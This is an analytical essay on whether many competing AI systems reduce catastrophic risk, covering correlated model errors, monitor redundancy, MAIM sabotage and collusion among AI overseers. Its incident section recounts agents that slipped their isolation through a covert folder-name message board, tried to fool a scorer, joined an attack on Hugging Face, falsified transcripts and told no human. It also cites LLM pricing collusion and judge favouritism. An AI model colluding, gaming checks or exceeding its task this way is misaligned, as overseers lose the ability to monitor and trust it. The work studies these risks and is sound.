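The formula fits harms that one system can cause and the others can't undo. An engineered virus would spread no matter how many well-behaved AIs there were. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that attackers have the advantage here, because developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a pathogen. They say attackers also have the advantage against water plants and power grids, whose software may go unpatched for years because the operators can't switch it off or the company that wrote it has closed. The Chrome web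 browser, they say, gets frequent updates and is easier to defend. Naam's optimism about software defence may therefore be right for browsers but not for water plants and power grids.

Other harms happen only if every system fails, and extra systems can make these much less likely. Suppose five AIs check the design of a bridge, and any of them can stop construction. If each misses a fatal flaw 5 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, all five will miss it about one time in three million.

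Shared weaknesses have opposite effects in these two cases. If the five AI projects always succeeded or failed together, their total risk would fall from 23 per cent to 5 per cent. If the five bridge inspectors always made the same mistakes, the chance of missing the flaw would rise from one in three million to one in twenty. Diversity is valuable when the systems check one another's work, but it increases the total risk when the world can't survive a single failure.

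Supporters of plural AI mostly have a third kind of case in mind, in which one AI starts a catastrophe and others may be able to stop it. Suppose each of five projects has a 5 per cent chance of going wrong, and the others contain four failures out of five. Each project then has a 1 per cent chance of causing an uncontained catastrophe, and the total risk is 4.9 per cent, almost the same as the 5 per cent risk from a single project with nobody to contain it. Five projects are safer than one only if they contain more than about four-fifths of failures. Ten projects would have to contain more than about nine-tenths.

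This assumes that a lone project would be as careful as each of the five. It might be more careful, since it would have no one to race, or less careful, since no rival would be looking for its mistakes. More projects also mean more chances that one will discover how to build AI safely. If that project shared its method, p would fall for every project that adopted it, but the discoverer would be giving competitors a valuable commercial secret. The others would also have to adopt the method before one of them failed.

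### One system may pull ahead

Rivals can contain an AI only if they are strong enough. Bostrom calls a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it is large enough for its holder to take control of the world. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022), a student dissertation, summarizes Bostrom's reasons for thinking that an AI might gain one. A large company wastes effort because its employees have their own interests, and some leak secrets or leave for a competitor, whereas the parts of an AI system could all share one goal. Even rivals who knew what the leader was doing would need time to adopt its methods, and by then the leader might have disabled their projects.

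Wu doubts that a breakthrough would turn into power so quickly. Scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, but the first atomic bomb exploded only in July 1945, and the United States did not gain control of the world even while it alone had the bomb. Rivals also don't need to match everything the leader can do, only to find a way to resist. This is a fair reply if AI research continues at a human pace, because seven years is plenty of time to respond, but it would be much weaker if AI compressed those years into months.

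The leading companies are still close together. The blog Planned Obsolescence puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google within a few months of one another over the last couple of years. OpenAI was far ahead with the public after it released ChatGPT in 2022, but by September 2026 Karpf judged that Anthropic was outcompeting it. But the number of serious contenders may be shrinking. Alberto sees two American companies dominating the frontier and expects others to have trouble catching up. Astral Codex Ten estimates that open models have stayed about six months behind.

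Even if the gap between AI developers stayed the same in months, the gap in ability could become huge. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. Even if the overall speedup were only tenfold, a decade of progress would fit into a year. A three-month lead would then equal two and a half years of progress at the old pace, and an open model six months behind would be five years behind. 80,000 Hours points out that, for the same reason, a company that paused for a month could lose far more than a month's progress.

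There are early signs of such a speedup. Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since the summer of 2026, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI says its agents do about three days of work for every day its human researchers work. Both claims come from companies describing their own products, and days of work don't translate directly into discoveries. A widening gap between the leader and its nearest rivals would be stronger evidence that a decisive advantage was coming. So far the leaders have stayed close, which is reassuring but may be a poor guide to what would happen once AI could do all the research by itself.

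One answer is to keep several companies at the same level, much as Brin wants AIs of roughly equal strength. Planned Obsolescence objects that a tighter race leaves less room for safety work. Likewise, in the race model, when everyone's skill is public, the leader's level of safety is its lead divided by e, so a leader with no lead takes no precautions. The balance that best prevents domination may therefore also encourage the most recklessness, unless common rules stop companies from cutting safety to compete.

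Planned Obsolescence suggests two other ways to limit a leading company's power. The company would have to sell any model that it used internally, so that it couldn't secretly keep a large number of AI researchers for itself. It would also have to train its models to obey the law rather than the company, and outsiders would check that it had done so. These rules address people abusing a lead, and would be less useful against an AI that had escaped its developer's control.

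### Mutual assured AI malfunction

States might prevent one project from pulling ahead by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stalemate in which neither side could attack without being destroyed. They argue that a state has reason to fear a rival's superintelligence because the rival could either lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. They therefore expect states to try to disable projects that threaten them, and a state that expects this has less reason to start one.

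The proposal includes a ladder of increasingly serious actions. A state would begin by spying on a project, then move to covert sabotage, such as tampering with training data or making chips fail more often. It would then escalate to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power plants, then physical attacks, and finally threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They also think it would be hard to avoid sabotage by building underground, because an underground data centre could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and total spending could reach several hundred billion dollars. To keep the arrangement stable, they want data centres far from cities, a shared understanding of each step on the ladder, and inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services.

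This is a much narrower kind of plurality than Naam's. The great powers restrain each other, while export controls and security measures keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and small hostile states. Open release of the most capable models wouldn't fit the plan. Because the restraint comes from people and governments, it could work even if AI systems couldn't check each other.

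MAIM has several weak points. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining escalation thresholds among the problems with no tidy technical solution. A missile launch is easy to recognise, but AI research advances gradually, often on the same kinds of chips that companies use to answer customers' questions. A state could attack a harmless project or wait too long to stop a dangerous one. If AI research sped up tenfold, the state would have a tenth of the time to notice and decide. An attack on a data centre might lead to a wider war between nuclear powers, especially if the victim thought the attacker meant to finish its own superintelligence in the meantime.

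Sabotage is also only a temporary measure. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect the standoff to last for decades, and hope states will use the time to develop inspections and other means of verification. In that respect MAIM is another form of pacing, one that uses sabotage instead of antitrust waivers and embedded evaluators.

### Failure without a culprit

All of these objections involve a dangerous project or a dominant system. The AI researcher Andrew Critch has argued that many AI systems could together cause a disaster without any one of them being responsible. If he is right, a watchdog looking for a rogue AI might never find one.

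Hendrycks and colleagues describe how competition could make people dependent on AI through a series of decisions that are each sensible for whoever makes them. A company lets AI write its emails, then manage projects, and eventually run whole departments and supply chains. Its managers may be uneasy, but competitors that rely on AI are faster and cheaper, so refusing would put the company out of business. Armies face the same choice, since an army without AI would lose to one that had it. In time the economy moves too fast for people to follow, and they forget how to do the work themselves. They could still switch the systems off in principle, but doing so would cut off their food and electricity.

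The formula for independent failures does not account for this danger, because people could lose control even if no AI had any chance of causing a catastrophe by itself. Using different models from different companies would not help, because the same competitive pressure acts on all of them. A monopolist would pose other dangers, but it could keep human managers without losing customers to a faster rival.

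One reply is Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that people and organisations will keep control of advanced AI. Companies don't hand over every decision that a machine could make more cheaply, partly because customers, insurers and courts hold them responsible when something goes wrong. Governments can also require a human decision from every competitor at once, so that nobody gains by removing it. Such a rule works within a country if the government enforces it, but rival armies would need an agreement that each side can verify, and an army that suspects the other of cheating has a strong reason to automate first.

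## Whether different AI systems fail independently

Backups multiply safety only if they fail independently, meaning that one failure doesn't make another more likely. In 1986, Knight and Leveson mentioned a recent plane crash in which a single vibration had affected all three parts of a triply redundant system (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*). Competing AI systems raise the same problem. Naam hopes that AIs from different developers will check each other, but an AI is unlikely to catch a mistake that it would have made itself.

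### Three monitors

Suppose three AI monitors watch the output of another AI for faults, and any one of them can raise the alarm. Each misses 10 per cent of faults. If they fail independently, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1 per cent, of faults. But if 30 per cent of each monitor's misses come from a weakness that all three share, they jointly miss about 3 per cent of faults, 30 times as many.

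Engineers can work this out with the beta-factor model of common-cause failure. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat call it the de facto standard, because the safety standard IEC 61508 considers it. If Q is the chance that one monitor misses a fault, and β is the share of its misses that have a common cause, the model splits Q into two parts:

Q = (1 − β)Q + βQ

With Q = 0.1 and β = 0.3, each monitor has a 7 per cent chance of missing a fault by itself and a 3 per cent chance of missing it along with the others. All three miss the fault if the common cause strikes or if they happen to make three separate mistakes:

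βQ + ((1 − β)Q)³ = 0.03 + 0.07³ ≈ 0.0303

The 10 and 30 per cent figures are illustrative and don't describe any real monitor. For physical equipment, *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* (Littlewood, 1996) reports that some data exist for β between 0.07 and 0.4. The table keeps Q at 10 per cent and varies β.

| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | Faults that all three monitors miss |
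|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% |
| 7% | 0.8% |
| 30% | 3.0% |
| 40% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 10% |

Three monitors with β at 30 per cent are still much better than one, which would miss 10 per cent. But adding more monitors with the same weakness would help almost nothing, however many were added, because the 3 per cent from the common cause would remain. Halving β would cut the joint misses to about 1.6 per cent.

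The model is crude because it recognises only individual failures and failures of the whole group, as a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handbook notes. It therefore ignores a flaw that two monitors share and the third doesn't. The NRC's own models of nuclear plants use a more detailed method that allows for such partial failures. Littlewood also doubts that β stays constant as the components improve. Suppose the developers of the three monitors halve each one's misses, from 10 to 5 per cent, by removing only individual mistakes. The shared 3 per cent remains, so β doubles to 60 per cent and the three monitors together are hardly any better than before.

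### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers have long had different people write the same program, hoping that the versions would fail independently. They run all the versions at once and take the majority answer. This method, called N-version programming, dates from 1978, according to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). By the mid-1980s a few real systems used two versions. If the two versions disagreed, Swedish State Railways turned its signals red, and the Airbus A310 disconnected the automatic control of its wing flaps and slats. Both systems were safe if one program failed, but not if both gave the same wrong answer.

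Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave 27 students at two American universities the same specification for part of a missile defence system. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor. Students could consult textbooks but not discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set might have removed the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all the programs on a million more cases and compared the results with those of a 28th program, which had already been through several million tests.

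Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and even the worst succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time. But in 1,255 of the million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input, and in two of those tests eight programs failed. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 127 tests with multiple failures.

Some of the shared mistakes were mathematical. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision of these programs. More than one programmer remembered only one of the two ways that three points can lie on a straight line when writing the check for it. Programmers at different universities made some of the same mistakes, and the student with the most experience of this type of programming made several that others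 also made. About half of all the faults occurred in at least two programs.

The experiment used one small problem, and most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson said they didn't know whether the result would extend to other programs. Some supporters of N-version programming attacked the study, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of making inaccurate statements about it. But the problem doesn't seem confined to students, since an earlier survey cited in the 1986 paper found common faults in about half of the redundant software systems in practical use in Europe.

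### Hard inputs are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programmers who never met could produce programs that fail on the same inputs. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. In Littlewood's example of software that flies an aircraft, landing in severe wind shear, where the wind changes suddenly, is harder to program for than level flight in good weather. If one program fails, the input was probably difficult, so another program is more likely to fail on it too.

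In the mathematical version, θ(x) is the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on input x. The average of θ over all inputs is p, the chance that a randomly chosen program fails. For any particular input, the chance that two programs both fail is θ(x)², so over all inputs it is the average of θ². By the definition of variance, this equals:

p² + the variance of θ

If two systems failed independently, the probability that both fail on the same input would be p², where p is the average probability that one fails. The actual probability is higher unless every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee think is unlikely in most applications.

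Two programs can fail together far more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if their programmers did not copy each other or read the same textbook. Suppose that 99 inputs in 100 are so easy that no program fails on them, while half of all programs fail on the other one. A single program then fails 0.5 per cent of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail 0.0025 per cent of the time. Instead, they both fail on a quarter of the hard inputs, or 0.25 per cent of the time, which is a hundred times as often.

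Eckhardt and Lee calculated how differences in the difficulty of inputs could affect a system that takes a majority vote among versions of a program. In one hypothetical case, a single version failed twice in 10,000 uses, and the goal was a system failure rate below one in a billion. Five versions would be enough if they failed independently, but with a plausible spread of hard and easy inputs, the system needed 17.

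Voting can even make failure more likely. If 60 per cent of programs fail on some input, a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs fails about 65 per cent of the time, and adding more programs pushes that figure towards 100. Eckhardt and Lee consider such inputs unlikely in well-made software. They are easier to imagine for AI systems that face a situation unlike anything in their training. An alarm that any one monitor can raise avoids this problem because it doesn't need a majority, but it would also produce more false alarms.

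### Imperfect independence still helps

Knight and Leveson concluded only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independence predicts. Their data still show a considerable benefit. In *N-version design Versus one Good Version*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000) calculated that an average program from the experiment failed about 7 times in 10,000 tests, while a majority vote of three programs failed about 19 times less often. If the programs had failed independently, the improvement would have been several hundredfold.

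Hatton (1997), in *Are N average software versions better than 1 good version?*, used the same data to argue that several average programs may be better than one good one, and that the advantage probably grows as the programs improve. Littlewood and colleagues doubt that this always holds. They looked at another experiment, in which researchers ran about 900,000 tests on each of 20 versions of a program, simulating several combinations of sensor failures. Voting reduced failures by a factor of 2 to 64, depending on the conditions. The benefit tended to be smaller when the individual programs were more reliable, the opposite of what Hatton predicted.

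One possible reason is that improving the programs can make them more alike. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. If everyone removes the easy faults, those that remain are more likely to be the hard ones that everyone missed. Something similar may be happening with language models.

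### Do language models make the same mistakes?

Cost used to be a major obstacle to N-version programming, since ten versions cost about ten times as much as one. The Shape of Code reports that language models have made programs so much cheaper to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. Extra versions are only useful if they have different faults, which depends partly on how different the models are.

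Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. Most of their evidence comes from two public leaderboards, Hugging Face's and Stanford's Helm, which record models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions both models got wrong and counted how often the pair chose the same wrong answer.

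| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same wrong answer, average pair | 42% | 60% |
| Same wrong answer if models guessed at random | 13% | 33% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5 per cent of pairs on Helm, agreed more often than they would have by guessing at random.

However, a good multiple-choice question includes a tempting wrong answer, so even people who have never met may agree on wrong answers more often than if they guessed at random. The figures are therefore compatible with Eckhardt and Lee's explanation and don't prove that the models have copied anything from each other. The 60 per cent also can't serve as β in the monitor example, because β is the share of one monitor's misses that all the monitors have in common, whereas Kim and colleagues start with questions that both models missed. Their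 measure matters most for voting, because two wrong models can outvote a right one only if they give the same wrong answer.

Having different owners made little difference. On Helm, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 2 percentage points more often if they came from the same company, after allowing for accuracy. On the Hugging Face leaderboard the difference was about 7 points, with another 8 if the models had the same basic architecture. This is evidence against the idea that having many companies automatically provides many independent checks. In one extreme case, a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two.

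More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a different measure, which they call CAPA. It compares how often two models agree with how often they would agree by chance, given their accuracy:

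CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A CAPA score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and 1 is the maximum. For example, two independent models that are each right 90 per cent of the time on four-option questions would give the same answer about 81 per cent of the time, nearly always because both were right. Two models with the same accuracy that matched on 91 per cent of the questions would score about 0.5. CAPA also accounts for how confident a model is in each option, so two models that split their confidence between the same answers count as similar even if they choose differently.

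Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on two sets of difficult questions. They checked whether this was because strong models get only hard questions wrong, and found that similarity was only slightly higher on the harder questions.

The finding that stronger models are more alike could partly reflect errors in the tests' answer keys. If a key is wrong, good models will agree in rejecting the official answer, and the researchers will count this as a shared mistake. The more accurate the models are, the larger the share of their supposed errors that could come from the key. The models are also old by now. Goel and colleagues used families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and the trend could have continued, stopped or reversed since then. Both studies also used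 mainly multiple-choice questions, while companies now want AI to monitor agents that work for hours with real software.

### When one model marks another's work

Similar errors matter most when one AI judges another. Kim and colleagues had strong models mark other models' answers without an answer key. The judges marked weaker models too high, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and stronger models too low, because they couldn't recognise correct answers to questions they got wrong.

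Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' answers and found that all nine favoured models similar to themselves. One judge, the largest of three Qwen models, accepted 71 per cent of the answers from the smallest and 67 per cent of those from a Llama model. Yet the Llama model was more accurate, scoring 51 per cent on a multiple-choice version of the questions against 41 per cent for the small Qwen model. The favouritism extended beyond models from the same family. Across all the judges, similarity still predicted higher marks after the researchers had allowed for the marked model's accuracy.

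A company that uses a rival's model to check its own can still get a lenient check, even if neither company wants this and neither model has aims of its own. To judge whether the models fail independently, the company would do better to compare their past mistakes than to consider who developed them.

Correlated judgements can also affect people who never chose to rely on AI. Kim and colleagues simulated employers that use language models to rank job applicants and interview the top quarter. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, almost everyone would get at least one interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got none. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case rejecting them was correct. Others may have been rejected by every employer because the models misjudged them for the same reason.

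### Where the similarity comes from

Companies train their language models on much the same text, so a mistake that is common on the internet can end up in all of the models. The companies could add different data, such as private records or measurements from their own experiments, but they have a commercial reason to use all the good text they can get, and the most useful text is likely to be useful to all of them.

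Training methods are also similar. After a model has learned from a large body of text, developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give helpful answers. Goel and colleagues found that the link between ability and similarity was stronger in models with this further training. They also looked at Mamba, an alternative to the usual architecture, and concluded that changing the architecture may not be enough to make models diverse. Kim and colleagues found that sharing an architecture makes errors more alike. Both findings can be true, because models with different architectures can be less similar and still make many of the same mistakes.

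Distillation, in which developers train one model on the outputs of another, can pass mistakes directly between them. Developers use it because it is much cheaper than training a model from scratch. It is one of the easier causes of shared failures to avoid, since someone choosing a set of monitors could insist that none of them learned from another's outputs, but it is hard to find out whether any did. The Google and Writer models, for example, behave almost identically with no public explanation, and distillation may or may not be the reason.

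Sharing suppliers can also make AI systems fail together. If two systems run in the same data centre, a power cut can stop both, even if they reason differently. Monitors that receive the same corrupted data may also reach the same wrong conclusion, much as a training tape in 1979 made several US warning displays show the same false attack. Separate hosting and separate sensors would help, and neither requires any advance in AI.

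Eckhardt and Lee identified the cause of shared failures that is hardest to remove, which is that some cases are difficult for every system. If disguised malicious code is hard for any present method to detect, it will still be hard to detect with monitors from ten companies.

### Making systems different on purpose

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that all the programmers came from the same population and worked however they liked. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered what would happen if a manager forced different teams to use different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method might then be easy for another. Littlewood later showed that forcing teams to use different methods could, in theory, make systems safer than they would be if their failures were independent.

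Suppose that a security camera has two AI monitors, and that half of all intruders come by day and half by night. One monitor misses 20 per cent of intruders at night and none by day, while the other misses 20 per cent by day and none at night. Each misses 10 per cent overall. If their failures were independent, both would miss the same intruder 1 per cent of the time, but here that never happens. Real monitors would not complement each other this perfectly, but the example shows why a system's weak points can matter more than its average score.

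For the same reason, a less accurate second monitor can be the better choice. If two monitors each miss 10 per cent of faults, and 30 per cent of those misses have a shared cause while the rest are independent, the pair will miss about 3.5 per cent. If the second monitor instead missed 20 per cent of faults, but independently of the first, the pair would miss only 2 per cent. Buyers who choose the top two models on a leaderboard may therefore get less protection than they could, especially if the best models are also the most alike.

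The evidence that this works for language models is indirect. Goel and colleagues trained models with seven to nine billion weights on answers from smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The larger model improved more when its errors differed from those of its teacher, which suggests that the smaller model supplied something the larger one lacked. The link weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers controlled for the difference in accuracy between the two. But they relied on differences that already existed, so the study doesn't show that diversity caused the improvement. They say that showing this would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable, and nobody yet has a good way to do that.

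Buyers could still measure how much two monitors' mistakes overlap before relying on both. This would be much easier if developers published models' answers to individual test questions along with their overall scores, as Goel and colleagues want. Measuring overlap would work reasonably well for common faults, because a few thousand tests would reveal many shared misses, but it would not work for rare disasters. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence when the required failure rate is extremely low. If two systems must not fail together more than once in a billion uses, a million tests without a joint failure would provide very little evidence that they meet that standard.

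## Whether AI systems would check one another or collude

Monitors can let a fault through by accident because they share a blind spot, or on purpose because they see it and agree to keep quiet. Choosing models with different weaknesses won't prevent collusion unless the models also have some reason to report each other. Naam's hope that rival AIs will check one another depends on their having such a reason.

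### Collusion as a design problem

Eric Drexler thinks developers can supply it. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* he recalls that the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky urged him to publish the idea around 1990. He argues that nobody needs to build a single superintelligent being, and that a large task could instead be divided much as an organisation divides it. To build a new flood barrier, for example, several models would compete to propose designs, and people would choose one with advice from other models that compete to find problems. Specialised agents would then do the work in small steps, while separate systems monitored the budget and the safety rules and reported to people. Nobody would have to trust any individual system.

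Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion harder:

- The AIs are numerous, so a plot has to include more of them.
- A single defector can ruin the plot.
- The AIs have different histories and opposing objectives.
- Information flows between them only through a few controlled channels.
- Each makes one decision without seeing much of what the others did before, which gives them little chance to build trust or punish a traitor.
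- They don't share knowledge of the circumstances that matter for plotting.

He argues that good engineering tends to produce these conditions anyway. A developer who wants reliable answers will use several different models and critics, and will get steadier results from models that don't change between problems.

Drexler claims that developers can build arrangements in which collusion fails, which is narrower than the case for having many competing AIs. One company could build such arrangements alone, and a market full of competing AIs might meet few of his conditions.

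### Why misaligned AIs might side with each other

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, expect any AIs that are "smart enough to matter" to collude. In *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?*, on the book's website, they imagine a few children governing a city of sociopaths. The sociopaths start out in warring factions, which keeps the children safe, and the children can reward informers from a chest of treasure. This works until the sociopaths are strong enough to take the chest.

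Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the competing AIs don't want what people want. If developers knew how to make an AI that did, they wouldn't need to set several against each other. They add that the motive to collude would be strongest when the plan was about to succeed, because once people had a superintelligence on their side, the other AIs would never get another chance at the resources they wanted.

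They also doubt that the monitors could do the job, because a monitor has to be clever enough to understand every trick the other AI might use, yet not so clever that it becomes dangerous itself. This problem is serious for some tasks but not for others, since checking work can be much easier than doing it, just as someone who can't cut a key can still test whether it opens a lock.

They also object that catching an AI that cheats may not help, because people may not know how to fix it. People could at least stop using that AI, but a competitor might keep using a similar one.

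### How much trust a plot needs

An example helps show where the disagreement lies. Suppose 20 AIs could take control from their overseers, but a single report would stop them. An AI that reports gets a reward worth 1. If all 20 keep quiet, each gets a share worth 100, but if an AI keeps quiet and another reports, the quiet one gets nothing. If each of the others independently keeps quiet with probability q, the expected value of keeping quiet is 100 × q¹⁹, which is more than 1 only if q is above 78 per cent.

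The table shows how this threshold changes with the number of AIs in the plot and the size of the prize. (All of the figures are invented.)

| AIs that must all keep quiet | Trust needed if a share is worth 100 | Trust needed if a share is worth 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 78% | 48% |
| 100 | 95% | 87% |

Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AI systems could gain far more from colluding than from any reward people can offer. But when a plot is large and one informer can ruin it, making the prize 10,000 times bigger reduces the trust the plotters need in one another by much less than one might expect. Drexler's conditions work mostly by keeping that trust low and the number of plotters needed high.

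The calculation stops supporting Drexler's argument in three situations. If three AIs are enough to do the damage, they need very little trust in one another. If the AIs expect the overseers to lose power soon, the promised reward is worth little to them, as it was to the sociopaths who could take the chest. And if the AIs all reason in the same way, their decisions aren't independent, and each can use its own reasoning to predict what the others will do.

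### Copies of one model

The prisoner's dilemma is the usual way to think about betrayal. Two prisoners in separate cells can each get a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both inform than if neither does. A selfish prisoner therefore informs. But if the other prisoner is an exact copy facing the same choice, the copy will almost certainly choose the same thing, so a prisoner who stays silent can expect silence in return. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, since neither choice causes the other, but an AI could follow it even if it isn't.

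Copies of a model may also have nothing to gain from betraying one another. If the model has picked up a goal about the outside world, such as keeping a certain company in business, every copy shares that goal and has no reason to obstruct the others. But if each copy cares only about its own score, one can gain at another's expense, and a developer can encourage this by rewarding copies for finding each other's faults.

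The cautious approach is to give reports from any number of copies no more weight than a report from one. Developers can also make it harder for copies to coordinate by keeping them from exchanging new information or acting at an agreed time. This requires developers to control the copies' communications, which OpenAI failed to do in July 2026.

### The message board

OpenAI launched tens of thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The company meant to isolate the agents from one another. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks the agents later discussed.

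On 8 July an agent with an impossible task noticed that it could create folders in a store of software packages that all the agents used, and it put a request for help in a folder's name. Within hours more than 50 agents were using folder names as a message board to reply to each other. The fullest account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two staff members of METR, an AI evaluation group, wrote with a researcher from Redwood Research. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 per cent took part.

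The agents had soon worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the research paper about the test and concluded that an automated scorer would check the record of their work and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. They looked to Hugging Face's systems for clues about how to fool the scorer. METR therefore inferred that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they already had.

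Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One concluded, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." At least one refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email the owner of a dataset from a hijacked system, and the agent that proposed it obeyed. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job or that they had no way to reach anyone. Others raised the matter on the message board, as if it were the proper authority.

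The incident is also the best evidence here on whether copies betray each other. OpenAI scored each agent separately, so an agent had little to gain from another's success. Yet agents shared their discoveries freely, and METR saw no sign of free-riding. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own task, including one that was reluctant until another agent told it the result would save hundreds of agents. Many volunteers had less to lose than it seems, because they thought the scorer would fail them anyway for having already seen the flag. Agents did sometimes put their own tasks first. One that had invented a way to send back information about the scorer removed it before finishing, because it thought the risk to its task was too high. That agent only withheld help and didn't expose any others.

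#### Whose agents they were

About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of an internal research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to the public. The research model was similar in size to Sol, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI had trained it for persistence and for working with other agents, among other things. The company believes the habit of cooperating through an official messaging tool spread to unofficial channels, and that training then rewarded it. Agents had been leaving each other notes in the package store since May.

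Because the agents were nearly all copies of one model and had been trained to cooperate, their behaviour is weak evidence of whether a Claude model would cover for a GPT model. METR mentions reports of improvised message boards among other companies' agents, which suggests that the habit isn't limited to OpenAI's models, but not that agents from rival companies would work together.

Different models can help each other without agreeing to. On 19 July, agents running on another internal OpenAI model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access to the package store. Keeping two models from talking to each other isn't enough to prevent this if one can find the other's tools.

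The table compares the incident with Drexler's conditions.

| What makes collusion harder | What happened in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Many AIs | About 1,200 agents used the board |
| One defector can ruin the plot | A refusal changed nothing, because the agent told no human |
| Different histories and objectives | Almost all the agents were copies of one model |
| Controlled communication | OpenAI intended this, but the agents got around it |
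| Single decisions with little visible history | Many agents ran for days and could read old messages |
| No shared knowledge of the circumstances | Agents had read the same paper and pooled what they learned |

Drexler could reasonably say that the agents colluded because nearly all of his conditions were missing. The incident counts more against his claim that the conditions are easy to provide. OpenAI wanted to isolate the agents and had strong reasons to do so. It also wants persistent agents that remember what they have done, because customers will pay for them, and such agents are very different from systems that answer one question and forget it.

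No agent had the job of reporting the others, another difference from Drexler's design. OpenAI tried something closer to that design afterwards. Its coding product has an optional second model that reviews risky commands before they run. In preliminary experiments, this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested. This is encouraging evidence that giving an AI the role of checker can matter, but it comes from the company whose agents caused the incident, and those agents had no opportunity to mislead or disable the reviewer.

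METR's investigation also depended on an AI checker. Many of the transcripts were so long that the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol read them, although copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing. In one case an agent had given a malicious code change an innocent description, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR had another Sol agent review the case, and that agent suggested that the summary might have been too harsh. METR found no specific case of Sol lying but couldn't rule it out. The agents had also falsified small parts of at least 96 transcripts while testing ways to fool the scorer. OpenAI set the dates that the investigation covered and could remove non-public information from the report. The two organizations agreed on the seven questions, and METR had already proposed close versions of six.

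### Collusion over prices

Experiments on pricing come closer to a test of rivals, because some mix models from different companies. Sellers who secretly agree to keep prices high break the law in many countries. Sellers can also keep prices high without an agreement, if each expects that cutting its price would start a price war. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes a 2020 study in which Calvano and colleagues showed that simple programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level in a repeated market game. Fish and colleagues later found the same behaviour in language models. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) recounts that the models had only a short instruction to maximise profit, and that prices rose within a few dozen rounds.

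Patience is what holds such an arrangement together. Suppose two shops charge a high price and share a monthly profit of 100. A shop that undercuts the other takes the whole 100 this month, but the price war leaves both with nothing afterwards. Let δ be the value today of one unit of next month's profit. Keeping the price high is then worth:

50 + 50δ + 50δ² + … = 50 / (1 − δ)

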